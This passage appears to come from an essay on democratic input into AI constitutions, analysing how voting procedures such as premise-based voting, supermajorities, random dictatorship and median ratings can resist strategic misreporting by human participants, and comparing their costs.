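2. It predicts from each participant's text how much that person would like the statement.
3. If at least 200 people support it strongly enough, the statement joins the list. The method then removes 200 of its supporters, who now count as represented.
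4. It repeats these steps with the remaining people, and accepts weaker support when it can't find enough strong support.

The removal step prevents a majority from filling the whole list, but it also gives participants a reason to hide their support for a popular statement. Suppose 240 people support statement X, 200 support statement Y, and one participant supports both. The method adds X first. If she is among the 200 people it then removes, Y has only 199 supporters left and may not get in. If she hides her support for X, X still gets in with 239 supporters, and she remains to give Y the 200 it needs.

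This process isn't independent either, because the result on Y depends on what she reports about X. She agrees with Y and gets it accepted by misreporting her view of X.

The usual idea of a false ballot fits badly here, though, because she can conceal her support for X by not mentioning the subject, which most people wouldn't consider a lie. But X doesn't exist yet when she writes her text, so she has to guess what the model will write and how it will interpret her silence. That makes a precise calculation very difficult.

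Boehmer and colleagues prove that the list will be approximately proportional even if the language model makes limited errors in writing statements or predicting support. The guarantee concerns the opinions the model would ideally infer, so it doesn't cover participants who deliberately misrepresent themselves. The list is also not a constitution. Each statement represents a different part of the public, so the statements may contradict one another, and a developer would have to decide how to handle the contradictions.

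### Who writes the constitutions in use

As of August 2026, McMullan and Frazier find that only Anthropic and OpenAI publish separate documents that set out their models' values for use in training. Employees write most of the text, with some outside consultation. No democratic process has approved either document, and no independent body settles disputes about how to interpret them.

Any OpenAI employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final version. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to public feedback. A 2026 commentary in The Volokh Conspiracy argues that Claude's revised constitution isn't really a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it. Public votes can therefore advise these companies but don't bind them.

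*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) observes that a small number of people still make many of the important choices in AI development. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that decentralized governance has yet to see real adoption in mainstream AI.

The documents have also become harder to put to a vote. The Public constitution is a list of 75 short instructions. Claude's constitution is now about 20,000 words long (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell 2026, *Scaling Laws*), and much of it explains and weighs reasons. Participants could vote on individual sentences, but those votes wouldn't determine how the sentences should fit together.

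Because the votes are not binding, participants have less to gain from misreporting their views. If a participant thinks there is a one in four chance that the company will act on the result, her expected gain from lying is a quarter of what it would be in a binding vote, while her discomfort at lying stays the same. A company that promised to follow the result would give the public more power but also increase the gains from strategic voting.

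It is hard to tell whether anyone has misreported their views in these exercises, because strategic answers look just like sincere ones. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes only spam, nonsense and duplicates as problems with submissions. Neither its discussion of limitations nor OpenAI's mentions strategic answers or coordinated voting, but this omission is weak evidence that participants answered honestly.

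## Choosing a design and paying its price

An organizer who can't tell strategic ballots from sincere ones can still choose a procedure that gives people less reason to lie. But by Theorem 2 of Dietrich and List, only a dictatorship can accept every profile, always give complete and consistent results, leave each proposition open to acceptance or rejection, and resist all manipulation. A workable design therefore has to give up one of these conditions or leave the result partly to chance.

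### Voting only on behaviors

Conclusion-based voting gives up completeness. In the running example, the company asks only whether the assistant should write one-sided political text (c). The proposal fails 660 to 340. Nobody who wants the group to share her view of c can gain by voting against that view.

Dietrich and List think this may be acceptable when the group needs no judgment on the premises, but a company writing a constitution does need one. It knows that most participants don't want c, but not whether they reject a (help with any lawful task that does no serious harm) or b (one-sided political writing does no serious harm). If they reject a, the assistant should perhaps also be more reluctant to write a villain's speech for a novel, whereas the vote has no bearing on the novel if they reject b.

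The company could put more behaviors on the ballot. With 200 behaviors and 1,000 participants who each judge 20, every behavior would get 100 votes. But users will still ask for things that nobody voted on. If the company generalizes from the votes to cover these requests, participants can gain by exaggerating, as they could in OpenAI's exercise with ranked answers.

### Requiring more than a simple majority

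A supermajority rule also gives up completeness, but it lets people vote on the principles. When everyone takes the connection rule as given, a, b and not-c can't all be true, so a consistent participant accepts at most two of them. The 1,000 participants therefore cast at most 2,000 votes for the three. With a threshold of 667 votes each, accepting all three would take 2,001, so the group can never accept them all.

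A threshold of 666 would be too low. If 334 people accept a, b and c, 333 accept only a, and 333 accept only b, then a and b get 667 votes each and not-c gets 666.

The same count works for any agenda. If the largest set of this kind has $z$ members, each participant accepts at most $z - 1$ of them, and the threshold $m$ has to satisfy

$$zm > (z-1)n, \quad \text{or} \quad m > n - \frac{n}{z}.$$

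In the example, a and b pass but neither c nor its negation does, so the group has two principles and no decision.

The threshold rises with the number of premises, to 751 for three and 901 for nine. Putting the connection rule on the ballot also raises it to 751, because the inconsistent set then has four members. At that threshold a and b fail too, and the group accepts only the connection rule.

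*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) calls a judgment set *deductively closed* if it contains every proposition on the agenda that follows from it. The supermajority result isn't, because it contains a and b but not c, which follows from them. The company may want to fix this by adding c, but that would turn the procedure into premise-based voting with a higher threshold. Four of the people who accept only b could then stop c by denying b, which would leave b with 666 votes. Under simple majorities, stopping c this way took 170 people.

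So the rule protects against manipulation only if the company leaves the gap open, or fills it in a way that doesn't depend on the votes for a and b. For example, it could announce in advance that the assistant's current behavior will continue whenever neither side reaches the threshold.

### Writing exceptions into the constitution

A company could also take simple majority votes on a, b and c, and publish all three results. The constitution would require the assistant to help with lawful tasks that do no serious harm, and not to write one-sided political text. Majority voting on each proposition is non-manipulable, so an opponent of c can vote against c and does not need to vote against a.

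This gives up consistency, because every participant agrees that c follows from a and b. Dietrich and List consider inconsistent collective judgments unattractive. That seems right for a court, which has to justify its verdict. It is less clear for a constitution, since legal codes contain many exceptions that don't follow from their general principles.

An exception without a reason is hard for the model to apply, though, because it's unclear whether the exception covers, say, a speech for a school debate. The method also protects only against lies about behaviors on the ballot. If the company will later use a to decide about crash diets, someone who cares about that decision may still vote dishonestly against a.

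### Relying on people's interest in the principles

Premise-based voting gives complete and consistent results for every profile, but participants can manipulate the conclusion. It is still strategy-proof for reason-oriented participants, who care only about the group's judgments on the premises. If everyone in the example votes truthfully, a and b pass and the assistant writes the text, against the wishes of 660 people.

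Relying on such motives is most reasonable when a principle will shape a model's answers to thousands of questions and public debate hasn't focused on one of its applications.

A wide margin also helps. In the example, it takes 170 lies to defeat b, so the organizer doesn't need everyone to be reason-oriented. A survey about motives wouldn't prove that voters are reason-oriented, because a strategic voter can also say that she cares about the principles.

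### Getting opinions to line up

An organizer can also give up the requirement that the rule work for every profile. List identifies a large class of profiles that never lead to contradictory majorities, using a condition called *unidimensional alignment*. A profile meets this condition if the participants can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The order has to be the same for every proposition, but the accepting side can be the left for one and the right for another.

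Suppose the 330 people who accepted only b come to reject it after a discussion. The participants can now line up from the most permissive to the most restrictive:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 participants | accept | accept | accept |
| 330 participants | accept | reject | reject |
| 330 participants | reject | reject | reject |
| Votes in favor | 670 | 340 | 340 |

The majority accepts a and rejects b and c, which is consistent. It is also exactly what the two people in the middle of the line think, and this is no coincidence. The supporters of a proposition fill the line from one end, so if they are a majority, they reach past the middle. The majority therefore agrees with the middle pair on every proposition on which the two agree, and their judgments are consistent. (If the middle two disagree on a proposition, the vote on it is tied.)

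List proves that on such profiles, majority voting on each proposition is the only method that treats all people alike and all propositions alike, and gives consistent results that are complete except for ties. Majority voting also cannot be manipulated there, because it is independent and monotonic.

The original profile can't be lined up. The 340 supporters of c would have to stand at one end, and each of the other camps would have to stand next to them, one because it shares their view of a and the other because it shares their view of b. When the connection rule is fixed, alignment requires at least one of these three camps to be empty, so a single stubborn person can break it. People who reject everything never cause a problem.

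The group can avoid the contradiction without perfect alignment. If 170 of the people who accept only b change their minds sincerely, b drops to 500 votes and fails, and the contradiction disappears. It also disappears if 161 opponents of c come to accept everything, which gives c a majority of 501.

The company could then keep premise-based voting. If a majority supports c, that majority also votes for every premise, so opponents of c can't defeat any premise however they vote. If premise-based voting rejects c, its supporters can't help it by lying, since they already vote for every premise. With this connection rule, people can therefore exploit premise-based voting on c only when it accepts c without majority support.

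### Whether deliberation has this effect

The best evidence concerns a related condition for rankings. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options can be arranged from left to right so that everyone has a favorite and likes other options less the further they are from it on either side. For example, people who discuss energy policy may come to agree that coal, natural gas and wind power run from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive, even if they still have different favorites.

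*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this with data from Deliberative Polls. In these polls, a random sample of people answer a survey, receive balanced briefing materials and spend a weekend discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts. They then answer the survey again. The researchers measured what share of participants belonged to the largest subgroup whose preferences were single-peaked along a common order.

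This share increased after deliberation, more so on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have learned the most. Participants didn't generally agree more about what to do, so growing consensus didn't cause the increase.

The corresponding share for the constructed profile is 67%, since removing either camp of 330 leaves a group that can line up. The share cannot fall below two thirds with this agenda, so the example is close to the worst case. Its participants also disagree about both how helpful an assistant should be and how harmful political writing is. Deliberation would have to merge these into one question, such as how permissive the assistant should be. Political content is also a prominent issue, and List and colleagues found that deliberation had smaller effects on prominent issues.

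Sharma, Potter and colleagues combined discussion with a vote on AI behavior in *Aligning AI with Public Values*. They had 114 Americans discuss how a language model should interpret a video of a presidential debate, first with a chatbot and then with each other. The participants then divided voting tokens among four options, including keeping the current model. The largest share went to having the model provide more specific facts. The researchers asked whether people found the process fair and meaningful, so the study shows that the format is practical, but not that it aligns opinions or makes votes honest.

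Discussion has a drawback too, because participants learn what the others think, which can help a strategic voter. They could also misrepresent their views during the discussion. Dietrich and List leave strategic behavior during deliberation to future research.

### Drawing one participant's ballot at random

Theorem 2 assumes that the same profile always leads to the same result. An organizer can drop this assumption by collecting complete judgment sets and drawing one at random as the group's judgment. In the example, the group accepts everything with probability 34%, only a with probability 33% and only b with probability 33%. Whichever set the organizer draws, the result is complete and consistent.

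A participant's ballot matters only if the organizer draws it, and then it becomes the result. Anyone with top-respecting preferences, meaning that she ranks her own judgment set first, therefore does best to submit that set. This doesn't apply to the oil company owner, who wants the group to reject what she believes. Majority voting makes honesty the best choice for a narrower class of preferences. Knowing the other votes doesn't help anyone gain by lying, so the organizer can publish them all.

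The organizer has to draw one person's whole judgment set. If the company drew one person to decide a and another to decide b, the group would accept c about 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.67), although only 34% of people support it. An opponent of c who accepts a would again have a reason to deny a, in case the company drew her for that question.

The obvious drawback of *random dictatorship* is that one randomly drawn person out of 1,000 decides everything, so even if 999 people agree, the remaining person's view wins with probability 0.1%. The method also leaves no room for compromise, as *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) notes. If half of the participants accept everything, half reject everything, and all of them would be fairly happy with accepting only a, the draw never selects that compromise. The same paper reports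 that when people rank options, random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof lotteries that never select an option if there is another that everyone prefers.

One variant drops the lottery when nearly everyone agrees. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) describes a rule that selects an option for certain if all but at most $k$ voters rank it first, and otherwise draws a voter at random. With 1,000 voters and $k = 10$, an option needs 990 first places. Suppose that 989 people rank X first, ten rank Z first, and one voter ranks Y first, X second and Z last. If she is honest, there is a lottery in which Y has a chance of 1 in 1,000 and Z has a chance of 10 in 1,000. If she pretends to rank X first, X wins for certain. She should be honest only if

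$$u(Y) - u(X) \geq 10\,\bigl(u(X) - u(Z)\bigr),$$

where $u$ is the value she gives each option. The variant is therefore safe only for people who like their first choice much more than their second.

Groups can't gain much by voting strategically under random dictatorship either. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that however a group votes, its favorite option can't win with a probability higher than the group's share of the population. But they also show that an organizer can't run this lottery with only the totals from comparisons between pairs of options, because it depends on voters' first choices. Suppose half of the voters have the order X, Y, Z and half have Z, Y, X. Every pair is tied, and X and Z should each win half of the time. If the orders are instead Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y, every pair is still tied, but Y and Z should each win half of the time.

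### Strategy-proof voting on a model's answers

An analysis from August 2026 applies such rules to the training of a whole model. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, represent participants' interests by the effects of the model's answers. Each query $z$ is a choice between two answers, and a list of numbers $\alpha_z$ describes how the first differs from the second. The model gives the first answer with probability $p_z$. Its *impact* is the average

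$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\left(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\alpha_z\right],$$

and participant $n$, who gives the features the weights $\theta_n$, gets a benefit of $\theta_n \cdot \psi$ compared with a model that chooses at random.

Suppose there is only one query, and the first answer is 2 points more useful but 1 point more one-sided than the second. A model that gives the first answer 80% of the time has an impact of 0.3 × (2, 1) = (0.6, 0.3). Someone who gives usefulness a weight of 1 and one-sidedness a weight of −3 gets 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so she would be better off with a random model. Someone who gives usefulness the same weight but doesn't mind one-sidedness gets 0.6.

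Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it gives each participant her favorite item from a menu of possible impacts that depends only on what the others report. They then look for simpler families of rules, because this result doesn't tell a designer how to build a strategy-proof rule.

One of these is *voting by issues*, which counts only which answer each participant prefers on each query. More support for an answer never makes the model less likely to give it. A participant's benefit is a sum over queries, and a false vote on a query can only move the model toward the answer she likes less. Exaggerating doesn't help either, because the rule doesn't count how strongly she feels.

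Random dictatorship belongs to this family. The company doesn't have to run a lottery, because a single model that answers with some randomness can match the lottery's average impact exactly or as closely as desired. If requests for one-sided political text were the only queries, this model would write the text 34% of the time.

The random dictatorship theorem is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding, because when a query has only two answers, the organizer needs to know only the share of people who prefer each one.

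In effect, voting by issues is conclusion-based voting on every query, so it produces behavior but no principles. It could still cover queries that nobody has judged, because a participant's weights predict which answer she would prefer. But the company would have to estimate these weights from a limited number of choices, and the analysis leaves out this step. If the company estimates them badly, a participant might get better predictions on the queries she cares about by answering other queries falsely.

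Ignoring how strongly people feel can reduce the total benefit. If 990 people slightly prefer one answer and the other 10 would suffer badly from it, a random dictatorship still gives that answer 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss in total benefit from such cases has no upper limit. This loss was limited in their four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers. In the language model dataset, which had 2,387 participants, some people were still worse off than under a random model.

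The analysis assumes that a fixed list of features captures what people care about and that the designer knows roughly what users will ask. The designer also sets each participant's weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this concentrates power in whoever sets the weights, and leave open who that should be.

### Ratings instead of yes or no

A company could ask for ratings from 0 to 100 and use the median. On any single question, nobody can move the median toward her own rating by lying. Bachmann and colleagues suggest median-based procedures for setting numerical limits, such as the most bias an AI system may show for a company to deploy it. A company that wants a more cautious limit could use the 250th lowest of 1,000 ratings instead. Dietrich and List show that rules that always select the rating at the same position in the order are also non-manipulable.

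Median ratings can be inconsistent across questions, as their 2026 theorem on many-valued judgments implies. Suppose that participants in the example rate a proposition 80 if they accept it and 20 if they reject it, and agree that c's rating should be the lower of the ratings for a and b. The median is then 80 for a and b but 20 for c, which is the original contradiction in numerical form.

Priorities that have to add up cause similar trouble. Suppose that three people divide 100 points among three principles:

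| | Honesty | Helpfulness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Median | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The medians add up to 150. If the company scales them down to 100, each principle gets about 33 points. Person 1 could then give all her points to honesty. The medians would become 50, 0 and 50, so honesty would get 50 points instead of 33. She loses on helpfulness and privacy, but if she mainly cares about honesty, she does better by lying. Ratings therefore work best for questions whose answers don't constrain each other.

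### Hiding the running totals

Organizers can also make lying harder without changing how they count votes, for example by keeping the totals secret until voting closes. Terzopoulou and Endriss proved that withholding information never makes a rule more vulnerable to manipulation, but it doesn't stop outcome-oriented voters, whose best ballot doesn't depend on the other votes.

The totals can also help honest participants. Someone who sees that two groups disagree about a statement might write a better one that both could accept. If b is a factual question, she might also reasonably learn from other people's answers. The organizer can preserve most of these benefits by showing the statements and arguments but not the counts. Honest participants then lose little, so hiding the totals seems worthwhile even if the protection is modest.

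The organizer's own staff should not see the totals either. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) studies a planner who chooses the order in which voters consider the options. Under approval voting, where people can support as many options as they like, a planner who knows nothing about the voters can't manipulate the result this way, but even coarse totals make manipulation possible.

### Drawing a representative sample

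A random sample makes it hard for organized groups to take part. In a country with 250 million adults, a random sample of 1,000 would include, on average, 0.004 members of a 1,000-member campaign. In an open call, all 1,000 could join, and 170 coordinated lies are enough to block c.

However, sampling doesn't change what the selected people want, and a smaller sample makes each vote more likely to be decisive. When 67% of people accept a premise, the chance that one more voter decides the result on it is about 1 in 6,000 with 100 other voters, compared with 5 in 10<sup>29</sup> with 1,000.

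A sample may also leave out people whose knowledge the others need. For instance, blind users may know best how a rule about describing images works in practice, but few of them would be in the sample. The company could let anyone submit statements and arguments but let only the sample vote. Briefing materials and experts, as in Deliberative Polls, would also help.

### Voting before the applications are known

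If participants don't know how the company will apply a principle, they can't reject it just to influence one application. Someone who accepts a and has never thought about political writing has no reason to deny a.

The objection about honest participants is strongest here, because people often discover what they think of a principle by seeing what follows from it. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, the principle of choosing the "least scary" response led the model to decline to write a scary story. A participant who had seen this in advance might have sincerely voted against the principle. Hiding the applications would prevent some lies, but it would also lead people to cast honest votes they later regret.

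A compromise is to show each participant a different random selection of applications. If principle a governs 200 behaviors and everyone sees ten of them, about 17 of the 330 people who accept only a would see the one about political text, far fewer than the 170 needed to defeat a. Each participant would still see a fair sample of what the principle does. Random selection wouldn't help if the press had already made political text the main issue.

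### Comparing the designs

For a company that mainly wants principles, the most promising combination may be to draw a representative sample, hold majority votes on broad principles, and put the few behaviors that dominate public debate on the ballot as possible exceptions. Opponents of those behaviors could then vote against them directly. A company that needs only a handful of decisions can ask about only those.

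| Design | Whose honesty it protects | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on conclusions only | People who want the group to share their view of the conclusion | No principles, and no guidance on other cases |
| Supermajority of 667 | People who want the group's judgments to match their own, if the company derives nothing from the result | No decision on c |
| Majority votes with exceptions | The same people, for behaviors on the ballot | Principles and exceptions that conflict |
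| Premise-based voting | People who care only about the principles | Can adopt a behavior that most people reject, and invites lies from those who care about it |
| Majority votes after deliberation | People who want the group's judgments to match their own | Slow and expensive, and opinions may not line up |
| One ballot drawn at random | Anyone who ranks her own judgment set first | One person decides, with no compromise |
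| Voting by issues on a model's answers | People whose interests fit the chosen features | No principles, and may badly hurt a minority with strong feelings |
| Median ratings | People who want each result close to their own rating | Results may contradict each other |
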